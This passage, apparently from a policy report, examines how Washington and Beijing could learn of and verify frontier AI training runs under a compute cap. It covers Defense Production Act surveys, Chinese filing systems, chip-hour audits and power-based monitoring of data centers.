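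Developers used to publish much more voluntarily. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's training compute in 2023, citing competition and safety, and most leading American developers now withhold the figure. Meta was an exception in 2024, reporting that training its largest Llama 3.1 model had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations on up to 16,000 H100s. Meta was giving away that model's weights, so it had less to lose by describing the training. The companies closest to a cap have the most reason to withhold their compute figures, because rivals can get a good idea from them of what a model cost and how efficiently its developer trains.

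### What Brussels can ask

American developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe must tell the European Commission more than they must tell Washington. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also keep a record of the model's training compute and time, and provide it to the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

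The European threshold of 10^25 operations is low enough to give warning of a 10^27 run. The developer would pass it on the first day and would know long beforehand that it was going to. The developer has no equivalent reporting duty in the United States.

European officials may still miss some of the runs that matter most, because a model that a company never offers in Europe may fall outside the Act. The record also doesn't have to list where the chips are. But the Act weakens one common objection to federal reporting, that developers can't reasonably work out how many operations they have used. Every large American developer with European customers already has to do this calculation.

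### The power that remains

The legal power behind the 2024 survey comes from section 705 of the DPA and did not depend on Biden's order. Section 705 lets the president demand information and reports from any person, require companies to keep records, inspect their premises and property, and take sworn testimony. A 2012 executive order passed the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS. BIS still surveys industry. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry. A survey of frontier AI compute would need perhaps 20 recipients.

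It is debatable how far this power extends to AI. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the DPA, including studies of whether American industry can support national defense. In the proposed rule, BIS made the connection in four ways:

- Weapons makers and cybersecurity companies already use AI, so the military needs to know who could supply it with the best models.
- The models have to be reliable enough for uses where a mistake could kill someone.
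- Hostile actors might try to disable or manipulate models that the military relies on.
- Adversaries might use similar models to attack the United States, and the defense industry has to prepare for this.

Critics of Biden's order replied that the DPA exists to get goods made for national defense, and that Biden was using it to regulate an industry he was worried about. They had a point about the safety tests, since a developer's results on a chatbot have only a loose connection to defense production. Open-ended quarterly reports are also harder to describe as a study than a single survey is. The case for asking about clusters is much stronger, because computing power is an industrial resource like steel or machine tools, and these surveys exist to count industrial resources. Trump revoked the order before any court had to decide whether the DPA allowed it.

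The argument would be harder still to sustain for a cap, because BIS wanted to know, among other things, whether the government should do more to stimulate the development of these models, and a cap would have the opposite purpose. If Congress passed a cap, it could write a reporting duty into the same law. Section 705 is therefore most useful before then, while officials are working out how much compute there is and where to set a cap.

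The DPA prohibits the government from publishing or disclosing confidential survey answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. The president would have to make that determination before showing the answers to Beijing as proof that American companies were obeying a cap. Unlike the law behind the EIA's survey, the DPA appears to leave BIS free to act on what it learns.

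### What BIS could ask for

BIS could do better than in 2024 by questioning chip suppliers and landlords as well as developers. It could ask developers about every run above 10^26 operations in the past year or planned for the next six months, including the expected operations and number format of each. It could ask Nvidia, Broadcom and the other chip suppliers to list their deliveries by address, and landlords such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave to name every tenant using more than 10,000 chips. Section 705 applies to any person, so BIS could include suppliers and landlords without showing that they train models.

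The 2024 survey took 88 days to prepare. A second one should be faster, because BIS already has the old questions and a list of likely recipients. In 2024, BIS also planned to use the White House budget office's standing approval for its industry surveys instead of seeking a new one. If a similar approval is still in place, BIS could avoid the months-long wait that the EIA faces. With a few weeks for drafting and 30 days for answers, Washington could probably have a decent picture of its frontier compute within about two months of deciding to run the survey.

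A company that refused to answer could currently be fined at most $10,000, about a quarter of the price of one GB300. The DPA also allows up to a year in prison for willfully failing to comply, which executives would take more seriously. Large companies with government contracts and pending export licenses have other reasons to answer. The fine would be most needed against a small developer that had already decided to break the rules, but it would be trivial to that developer.

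### The December 11 deadline

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War with an expiry date, and it has renewed parts of the law at least 53 times since. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four sections that don't expire, and Section 705 is not one of them. The renewals have recently become very short:

| What happened | New expiry date |
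|---|---|
| Congress let the law lapse in October 2025 and revived it in November | January 30, 2026 |
| Congress extended it in the annual defense bill in December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Congress extended it in a stopgap spending bill in September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The latest DPA extension takes up one sentence of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), between provisions on a food aid program and fees for regulating chemicals. The House approved the stopgap by 370 votes to 48, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026), a trade association's summary. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that it became law on September 2. There is no sign in this history that Congress wants to abolish the DPA, since it keeps attaching the extension to bills that get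 held up for other reasons.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would end this cycle by extending the law to September 30, 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. Nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information to $100,000, about the price of two and a half GB300s. It would narrow the president's power to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders but leave the power to collect information largely intact. The main new limit would be a ban on using that power to obtain sensitive personal information, which wouldn't be needed for a survey of chips and training runs. The bill would also create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defense, but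 this wouldn't require developers to report their training runs.

As of November 30, Congress had not agreed on what would follow the stopgap. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quoted Senator Mike Rounds as expecting another temporary measure until February or March, and reported that the administration had suggested March 31. If that measure includes the DPA again, BIS will keep its power for a few more months, which is long enough for one survey but not for the seven quarters of follow-up in the 2024 proposal.

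A lapse would probably be short, like the one in 2025, though the one before that lasted from October 1990 to August 1991. During a lapse, BIS could not use Section 705 to compel a developer to answer a new survey. Officials could still ask for answers, because one of the four sections that don't expire allows the government to make voluntary agreements with industry.

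## What Chinese developers must tell Beijing about training runs

Chinese developers file far more paperwork about their models than American developers do. But no publicly known Chinese rule requires them to report a training run because of its size, and most of the paperwork is due after the run has ended, shortly before a product's public release. If officials learn about large runs earlier, they probably do so by talking to the companies, and there is little public evidence about what they ask.

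The table shows whether each channel would reveal the 10^27 run from the earlier example.

| Channel | Who gets the information | When | Would it reveal the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | CAC | Within ten working days of a service's launch | No |
| Generative AI filing | Provincial and national CAC | After training, before public launch | Only that the model exists, and perhaps some details of its training |
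| Ethics review | The developer's own committee, outside experts and a national platform | Before research starts, or soon after | Perhaps, but without a compute figure |
| Cloud customer records | The cloud company, and officials who ask | During the run | The number of chips rented, but not what they are doing |
| Technology export registration | Ministry of Commerce | Before a transfer abroad | No |
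| State-funded computing centers | The center's staff | During the run | Yes, if the run is at the center |
| Party committees and state directors | The Party or a state investor | Any time | Unknown |
| Summonses and informal meetings | Whichever agency calls the meeting | Any time | If officials ask |

### Two filings with the CAC

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, describes two filing systems that the CAC runs side by side. The older one dates from March 2022 and originally covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for users. A company must file within ten working days of launching a service that has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", terms broad enough to cover most large consumer platforms.

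*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) uses screenshots in the registry's user manual to work out what companies file. A company must name each dataset it used to train the algorithm and give its source. It must also disclose any use of biometric or other personal information and upload a security self-assessment. The public sees only a short summary, often so vague that an outsider could have guessed it. Sheehan and Du found that the registry apparently did not give officials access to companies' code, though some observers had assumed it did.

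The second filing, for generative AI services, is much harder. Before launch, the company gives provincial officials test accounts so that they or their contractors can try the model. If they don't like its answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 agreed that the tests focus on political and other sensitive content.

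Bit Wise lists five attachments to this filing, none of them about compute: the security self-assessment, the service agreement, the data labeling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. According to some Chinese compliance guides, the main application form also has an entry for the computing resources used in training, alongside the model's architecture and the size of its training data, but outsiders know little about how much detail officials expect there.

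Even without a compute figure, an engineer at the CAC could make a decent estimate from the other two entries. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with a trillion weights trained on 167 trillion tokens would take about 10^27 operations. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so the engineer would have to count only those. The estimate would also leave out reinforcement learning. There is no public sign that anyone at the CAC does this calculation, and it would come too late to stop the run.

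The closest published requirement concerns hardware. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, tells developers how to do the security assessment that goes with the filing. The final version of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* added a clause on assessing the supply chain security of a model's underlying hardware and software, presumably to find out whether a foreign supplier could cut the developer off. A full answer might identify the type of chip, which would help Beijing count the smuggled chips in China, but a developer has no obvious need to say how many chips it used or for how long. A developer with smuggled GB300s would also have good reason to be vague.

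These filings give Beijing a fairly complete list of public products. Some app stores require new apps to have a registration number, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) may take down services that haven't filed. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the harder filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler local registration because they use a model someone else has already filed.

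By August 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had completed only 190 filings, and one lawyer told Bit Wise around that time that it was already struggling to keep up. In September and October 2026 alone, it completed 133, more than two a day. Perhaps half a dozen of the companies that have filed could attempt a training run of 10^27 operations, and officials have no apparent reason to handle their filings differently from those of a homework app.

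### Models that never become a public service

The generative AI rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that they don't cover internal research and use. A developer could train a model above the cap, use it only to write its own software or help design its next model, and never file anything with the CAC. This gap is serious because a company's strongest model may be most valuable to it before anyone else has it.

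Research models can also stay outside the filing system. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China in May 2024, and only about 45% had completed the filing. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions, and Bit Wise points out that these institutions may never have planned to offer them to the public.

A developer that only publishes a model's weights may also fall outside the filing requirement, because publishing weights isn't necessarily providing a service. The company that builds a chatbot with the weights would have to file instead, and it may know little about how the developer trained the model. China's leading open-weight developers also run their own chatbots or sell access to their models, which narrows this gap in practice. But a developer could still publish the weights, or launch a service abroad, well before it files in China.

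Even after a developer files a chatbot, the register may not show when a new model replaces the old one. The CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing in September and October. Developers may be filing new models as new services, or officials may be handling many upgrades informally.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of restricted and prohibited exports. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, including some for large models, agents and computing clusters, and others are in biotechnology and solar power. The proposal was open for comment until November 15. In the meantime, the Ministry of Commerce notice *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) requires companies to register before they sell any of the 40 technologies abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take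 control of it. They must name both parties and give the destination, the technology, its use and its expected price.

The final rules could give the ministry more information. In Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson promised near-automatic licenses for companies that open-source a listed technology or send it to computing centers they build and run abroad. So a developer might have to notify the ministry when publishing the weights of a model on the list. The ministry might also learn of some of the overseas compute now missing from Beijing's records, though the spokesperson did not mention rented capacity, such as the Oracle site ByteDance uses in Malaysia.

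Export licensing wouldn't reveal a training run inside China. A developer wouldn't need an export license to sell access to its model over the internet or to keep the model in China.

### Ethics review

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes Chinese AI safety regulation as concentrating on "entry points", which in practice often means a product's public release. Ethics review is an exception because it is supposed to happen before research begins.

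Since December 2023, Chinese companies, universities and institutes have had to put ethically sensitive research through a review committee. Some research also needs a second review by outside experts, including the development of algorithms that can mobilize public opinion. On a broad reading, this includes any general chatbot model. The developer must register the project on a national platform within 30 days of approval. Regulations specific to AI ethics review followed in 2026, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China.

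On paper, this registration requirement gives Beijing its best warning of a large run. The warning is still rather late, because a developer that started a 100-day run on the day of approval could be 30 days in before it had to register. The reviewers mainly consider the purpose of the research and its risks to people. A developer could also register several models, or a year of experiments, as one project without identifying any single training run. It is unclear whether leading developers go through this process for each new model, and they may well treat it as a formality.

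### What cloud companies know

China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that provide network services to verify customers' identities, keep network logs for at least six months and help the police and state security agencies when asked. Licensed data center operators also report details of their customers and internet addresses to MIIT's provincial branches. Officials designed these systems mainly to trace illegal websites and the people behind them, and the requirements don't appear to cover the size or purpose of a computing job.

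For finding a large training run, a cloud company's invoices would be more useful than anything it is required to report. A 100-day training run of 10^27 operations on Huawei's 910C chips would take about 360,000 chips, or 860 million chip-hours. No cloud company could provide that much without a contract and a bill, and very few customers would need it. An official who asked each large cloud company for its ten biggest customers would probably find the run in a few days. The invoices would show which customers to question, but they wouldn't prove that a customer was training a model, because running a popular chatbot can take just as many chips.

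The main weakness of customer records is that China's largest AI companies often train models on their own clouds. Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance all run cloud businesses and develop models. When Alibaba trains a model on its own cloud, there may be no outside customer to record. An official would have to ask how the company divides its chips between departments, which is a much more intrusive question. Customer records are therefore most useful for watching startups that rent their chips.

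State-funded computing centers have the best view of individual jobs, because their staff schedule the work and often help customers adapt their software to Huawei's chips. Peng Cheng Lab, a provincial government lab in Shenzhen, provided infrastructure for Huawei's PanGu language models, according to MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. The lab also leads a project with Huawei to connect computing centers across the country. The state would have little need for developers to report models trained in such a lab.

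Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation* describes an office in western Beijing, opened in July 2024, where companies can register algorithms and get help with their large-model filings. The computing center that runs the office, founded jointly by Huawei and local government bodies, also rents out chips.

But these municipal computing centers have been far too small for a frontier run. The one in western Beijing had 500 petaflops in early 2024, about as much as 500 H100s. At 40% utilization, it would need almost 160 years to reach 10^27 operations. All the city's centers together had a little over 5,000 petaflops and would need about 16 years. Capacity has grown a lot since then, but frontier developers need far more chips than a typical municipal center has. The state therefore knows most about smaller training runs,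 which are the least relevant to a cap.

### The Party and state shareholders

Party rules require any organization with at least three Party members to set up a branch, so every large Chinese AI company has one, and the biggest have committees with full-time staff. A Party secretary who is also a senior executive could easily find out about a training run that used most of the company's chips. It is almost impossible to determine from outside whether the secretary would pass this on, and to whom.

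ByteDance provides some of the better-documented evidence of political supervision at a company that trains frontier models. In 2018, after regulators had punished the company over vulgar content, the vice-president who headed its Party committee called for correct political direction in all its products. This doesn't show that the committee takes an interest in compute.

The state also owns small stakes with unusual rights, often called golden shares. In 2021, a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund set up by the CAC, bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. In 2023, a company linked to the same fund took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. A director can ask management questions that a regulator might not think of.

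Both stakes were in subsidiaries that distribute news, video and other content, which suggests the state wanted influence over content. Neither stake gives the state a seat on the parent company's board, and a director of a video business might never see the budget for a training run elsewhere in the group. State funds have also invested in several AI startups, where investors would normally hear about the largest expenses. Nobody has shown that the funds pass this information to regulators.

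These channels could give Beijing very detailed information about training runs, or almost none. The known cases nearly all concern content, but content is also the part of state supervision that companies and officials are willing to discuss publicly.

### Summonses and informal meetings

The evidence is a little better for meetings, because participants sometimes talk to journalists. In August 2025, Reuters reported that officials had called in companies including Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, which all train large models, to ask why they were buying Nvidia's H20 chips when they could buy Chinese ones.

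The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips for its next model, but that DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's for training after technical problems. If this is right, officials knew that a large run was coming and tried to influence which chips DeepSeek used. No American agency is known to have done anything similar. However, the report relied on unnamed sources, and it doesn't show that officials knew how large the run would be.

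AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, describes further talks that year between the authorities and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials would find it hard to discuss unreleased models seriously without some idea of what the companies were training. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, officials also considered licensing requirements for frontier models and restrictions on funding for AI startups. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* names the Ministry of Commerce as the lead regulator and reports that the talks covered moving key training data overseas.

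In the H20 case officials wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and in 2026 they wanted to keep technology from leaving the country. They did not hold these meetings to count training operations. Journalists also hear about only some meetings, probably the ones that annoy companies most. If a developer quietly described its training plans to officials each year, the public might never find out.

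### Can Beijing learn whatever it asks?

The argument that Beijing can make developers disclose their training runs is fairly simple. It would need to ask only about six companies, all of which depend on the state for permits, electricity and, increasingly, chips. None could realistically go to court to avoid answering. Sheehan and Du argued in 2022 that even a registry with little detail would help officials see what information they lacked and give them a basis for further demands. The CAC's later practice supports this. Within about two years, it moved from collecting short forms after launch to testing generative AI models before launch.

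Skeptics reply that the state's knowledge is scattered. The CAC, MIIT and the NDRC's local offices each keep their own records, the Ministry of Commerce is starting to register technology exports, and ethics reviews go to another platform. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on a separate state-led project to evaluate large models. The agencies can do their own jobs without sharing files, and no public document assigns any of them to compile an overall picture of frontier training.

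Sources gave Bit Wise conflicting accounts of the CAC's filing process. Some said provincial offices test models themselves, while others said they only forward documents to the national office. Lawyers also disagreed about whether a company or the CAC starts the process. MERICS saw a risk that bureaucratic infighting could lead to fragmented and wasteful investment in the national computing network. The later glut of half-empty data centers suggests this concern was reasonable.

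Officials may also not understand the answers. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to the CAC with metaphors and simplified language. The meeting took place in 2022 or earlier, and the CAC has handled more than a thousand generative AI filings since. It is also much easier to understand how many chips a training run used, and for how many days, than how an algorithm works.

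If a senior official asked DeepSeek whether it was in the middle of a training run above 10^26 operations, DeepSeek would probably answer the same day. But Beijing seems to lack routine knowledge of training runs, because nobody appears to ask every developer the same question on a fixed schedule. A cap on training compute would need both direct questions and routine reporting. An official wouldn't know to ask about a run without some reason to suspect it, and a developer that had decided to break the cap would have no reason to volunteer it.

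What China's security services know could change this assessment. They can demand help from any company and have long-standing concerns about American chips, so they may already know a good deal about frontier training that the civilian ministries don't. There is no public evidence of this, but there wouldn't be any even if it were true, because the services don't publish what they collect.

### Recent rules

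Almost all of the many AI rules China has written since 2025 concern content, data or users. An amended Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a clause on AI, which describes computing power as infrastructure the state should promote. The clause also calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, which could support a reporting rule later, but it doesn't require developers to report anything.

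Another new rule, on AI companions, shows that Chinese regulators are comfortable with numerical triggers. A provider must do a security assessment when it launches a service, makes major technical changes, or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to a University of Cologne blog. A trigger at 10^26 operations would be just as easy to write. But user counts indicate how many people a service could influence, which is what the CAC has always cared about most.

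The authorities are paying more attention to frontier risks. AI Safety in China (2026) reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of human control over AI and the use of AI in biology as risks. In the same month, TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The original was non-binding guidance, and the new version is not known to require reports on compute either.

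Such a duty would naturally belong in a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, has had one in its legislative plan since 2023, but it had not become law by October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Groups of legal scholars have published their own drafts. The government has also been wary of burdening developers. The CAC softened its generative AI rules before finalizing them in 2023, and the next year its head promised to lower companies' compliance costs.

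### Is there a Chinese 10^26 report?

China is not known to require routine reports like the quarterly ones BIS proposed in 2024. Its closest substitutes are the generative AI filing, which covers nearly every major developer but only after training, and ethics review, which should happen before training but has no compute threshold. The United States no longer requires such reports either, so neither government routinely learns that a developer has started a run above 10^26 operations.

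Beijing could create a duty to report training runs faster than Washington could. It wouldn't need a new law, because the CAC or MIIT could tell the six or so leading developers to report every planned run above the threshold. The first answers could arrive within two or three weeks, compared with about two months for a BIS survey. To include internal models, the duty would have to begin when a developer reserves the chips, long before anyone decides whether to release the model. It would also have to cover runs on rented chips in places such as Malaysia, where the CAC has no jurisdiction over the data center but has plenty of power over the Chinese company using it.

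## Testing whether the reports are true

Even if both governments required developers to report every large training run, the reports would help only if officials could catch false ones. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them. China isn't known to have one either.

The less intrusive checks mostly test whether officials know about every chip that could train a model, which *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calls completeness. Checking what the chips are doing requires access to the developer's logs, staff or machines.

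| Check | What it can catch | How ready it is | Beijing at home today | Washington at home today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing records | Missing sites and chips | Ready | Yes, mostly from state records | Partly, because many records are private |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Ready | Yes, but informants take large risks | Yes, though no program covers compute |
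| Inspection | Missing or extra chips | Ready | Yes | Yes, while section 705 of the DPA lasts |
| Chip-hour accounts | Unexplained computing time | Ready in a basic form | Yes | Yes, if BIS demands the logs |
| Re-running declared work | False logs | Basic version possible, strong version needs research | With cooperative developers | With cooperative developers |
| Power and network monitors | Undeclared training | Laboratory tests and designs | Pilots only | Pilots only |
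| Meters inside chips | Too many operations | Years away | No | No |

### Comparing records

Officials can start with the sales records that chip makers and distributors already keep. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of these records and comparing them with inventories and aerial images. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point.

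Officials could use electricity records to set an upper limit on any compute missing from the sales records. They would add up the power entering the grid, then subtract what known customers use and what is lost in transmission. Hidden sites could use no more than the remainder, unless they generate their own power.

National totals are too coarse to reveal one training run. Americans use about 480 gigawatts on average, and the grid loses roughly 5% of its electricity on the way to customers. That loss is about a hundred times the 230 megawatts needed for the 10^27 example. Officials would have to make the calculation for each district or substation, where an extra 230 megawatts would be hard to overlook. Beijing could do this much sooner than Washington, because state-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid, while the United States has about 3,000 utilities.

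Staffing records are weaker evidence but could still help. American employers report wages to state governments every quarter, and Chinese employers pay social insurance for their staff. Either government might notice an obscure company with the payroll of a frontier developer, although privacy law limits how American officials can use wage records.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

An employee might know that a company has hidden a run, what the run is for and who approved it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but they don't know how well the programs would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

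If 100 people knew about a hidden run and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With ten people, it would be 18%. The real chances are probably lower, because colleagues tend to share loyalties and fears.

Washington could reward informants as its securities regulator does, by paying them 10% to 30% of the large penalties they help collect. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but exceeding a federal cap wouldn't necessarily count as such a risk.

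China has used tip-offs against unwanted computing before. In May 2021, Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for reporting suspected cryptocurrency mines. But a Chinese informant faces more danger if a local official supports the company, and has little chance of going to the press if the authorities ignore the report.

Inspectors can also question employees separately and look for contradictions. Either government could start doing this now, since it needs no new technology.

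### Inspections

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access. The inspectors would count the chips in each declared data center and install security cameras to make sure none were removed. The 116,000 GB300s in the example would fill about 1,600 racks, so an inspector who spent a minute at each would need about 27 hours. Opening some of the servers and comparing serial numbers with the supplier's records would take longer.

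Inspectors might also visit other large users of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests checking every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has secretly turned it into a data center.

Beijing could send inspectors to any site in China at short notice. Section 705 allows inspections in the United States, but a company that refused entry could probably insist on a warrant.

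### Accounting for chip-hours

An auditor can check how a developer used its chips by asking for a log of every large job and adding up the chip-hours. The auditor is trying to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Cloud companies already keep much of this information for billing. Ansari rates such records as usable now, and describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours. Providers would set warnings at certain fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But a provider would not see the hours a customer bought elsewhere, or the work a company did on its own chips.

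The run in the example needs about 280 million GB300 chip-hours. Colossus 2 has roughly the computing power of 600,000 GB300s, which provide 1.44 billion chip-hours in 100 days. A hidden run would use 19% of those chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for at least 81% to rule one out. The table repeats the calculation for other sites and periods, converting all chips to GB300s.

| Chips being checked | Period | Share a hidden run would take | Share the operators must account for |
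|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | One year | 98% | 2% |
| A cluster of 116,000 GB300s | One year | 27% | 73% |
| Colossus 2 | 100 days | 19% | 81% |
| Colossus 2 | One year | 5% | 95% |
| All AI chips in China | 100 days | 17% | 83% |
| All AI chips in the United States | 100 days | 2.4% | 97.6% |

Larger sites and longer periods require more complete accounts, because a hidden run of the same size takes up a smaller share of the total. Training in 8-bit would halve that share, and Colossus 2's operator would then have to account for about 90% of the site's time over 100 days.

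Ordinary downtime could use up much of this tolerance. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 run kept effective training time above 90%, which still left up to 10% lost. On Colossus 2, a year of losses at that rate would be enough to hide a 10^27 run, so the operator would need to prove that the chips were idle. China's half-empty data centers pose the same problem on a larger scale. Power records can help, because idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones.

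An auditor also needs a utilization figure to convert chip-hours into operations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using a default value if nobody has measured it. But if the auditor assumes 40% and the developer achieves 50%, the estimate will be a fifth too low, which is twice the error an inspector could accept for a run near the cap.

Beijing could demand these accounts now, starting with the state-funded computing centers. Washington could use section 705 to get them from the largest chip owners. Neither government could rely on the accounts without a way to test whether the logs were true.

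### Re-running declared work

An auditor can test a log by choosing entries at random and rerunning parts of the declared work. The developer supplies the code, the data and a saved copy of the model from just before the chosen step. If the new result matches the log, the entry is probably true.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many checks an auditor needs. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, no matter how many records there are.

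A hidden run would take far more than 0.1% of a site's time. Over 100 days, it would take 19% of Colossus 2's time. If false entries covered that share, 15 checks would have the same 96% chance of finding one. If they covered 5% of a year, about 60 checks would be needed for that chance. These numbers assume that every entry covers the same number of chip-hours and that a false entry always fails the test.

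Making sure that false entries fail is much harder. AI chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so the auditor has to allow for small differences. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool such a test is an open research problem.

Re-running a developer's work would expose its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart think two rival countries would need a data center that both trusted, which they say would be difficult to achieve. A government checking a domestic company could start more simply by having its engineers watch the company repeat the work on the company's own machines.

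Washington could run stronger checks at the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have supercomputers and long experience with classified work. Beijing has state labs with suitable machines, but Alibaba might not want to give its code to Peng Cheng Lab, which works closely with Huawei.

### Monitors on power cables, networks and chips

A continuous power monitor could detect work that a developer left out of its log. During a typical large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly compute together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter designed to detect this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. Most attempts at concealment failed, and the most successful one made training much more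 expensive.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Utility meters usually record about every 15 minutes, so a government would have to install its own meters or get detailed data from the operator.

A sensor closer to the chips can learn from a recording what permitted work looks like and flag anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on real hardware. The system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. But a corrupt recording could make it miss training without any warning.

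The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each of 116,000 chips had a monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would get about 13,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine the readings across the cluster before the alarms were useful.

Network monitoring is still at the design stage. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would record digital fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data center. An auditor could later ask for the original data behind a fingerprint and check that it came from the declared work. The device should make it difficult to send a secretly trained model out through the monitored cables, but it wouldn't stop hidden work inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

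The most direct method would be counting operations inside each chip. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak against a hostile owner. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would become common sometime between 2032 and 2034.

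Rapid growth in compute could shorten the second stage. If every new chip had a meter and total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, metered chips would provide 84% of it after two years. But Washington would still need another way to monitor the chips already in use.

In the long run, Washington is better placed than Beijing to require such meters, because American companies design nearly all the AI chips used in the United States. Beijing could order Huawei to include them, but about half the compute in China comes from foreign chips.

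### How reports go wrong

Chinese officials have often reported activity that didn't exist, because good numbers help their careers. In January 2018, Inner Mongolia, the region that includes Horinger, admitted that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 was fictitious. Nobody has shown that the region's figures for computing power are false, but officials have similar reasons to inflate them. The rush to build computing centers that then stood half empty shows how strong those incentives can be.

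Overreported capacity is less dangerous than a hidden cluster, but it makes reports harder to check. An auditor who finds 20,000 fewer chips than a province reported can't easily tell whether the missing chips never existed or are somewhere else.

Officials can also falsify reports to hide what a real site is doing. Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, supported a cryptocurrency mine, where computers earn digital money by solving numerical puzzles. The South China Morning Post reported that the mine had 160,000 machines and used a tenth of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020.

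The company posed as a big data and cloud computing business. *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* (Shen, 2023) reports that Xiao presented it as an example of the local digital economy and told the company to "put up a performance" when other officials visited. He also asked government departments to fabricate records to hide its power use.

Much of this account comes from Chinese state television, which was making an example of Xiao after he fell from power. But if it is broadly right, Xiao was hiding the mine when he should have reported it to higher officials. Satellite images would have shown a large computing site, which was consistent with the cover story.

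Smuggled chips would create a similar problem at company level, because under a cap their owners could lose them by reporting them.

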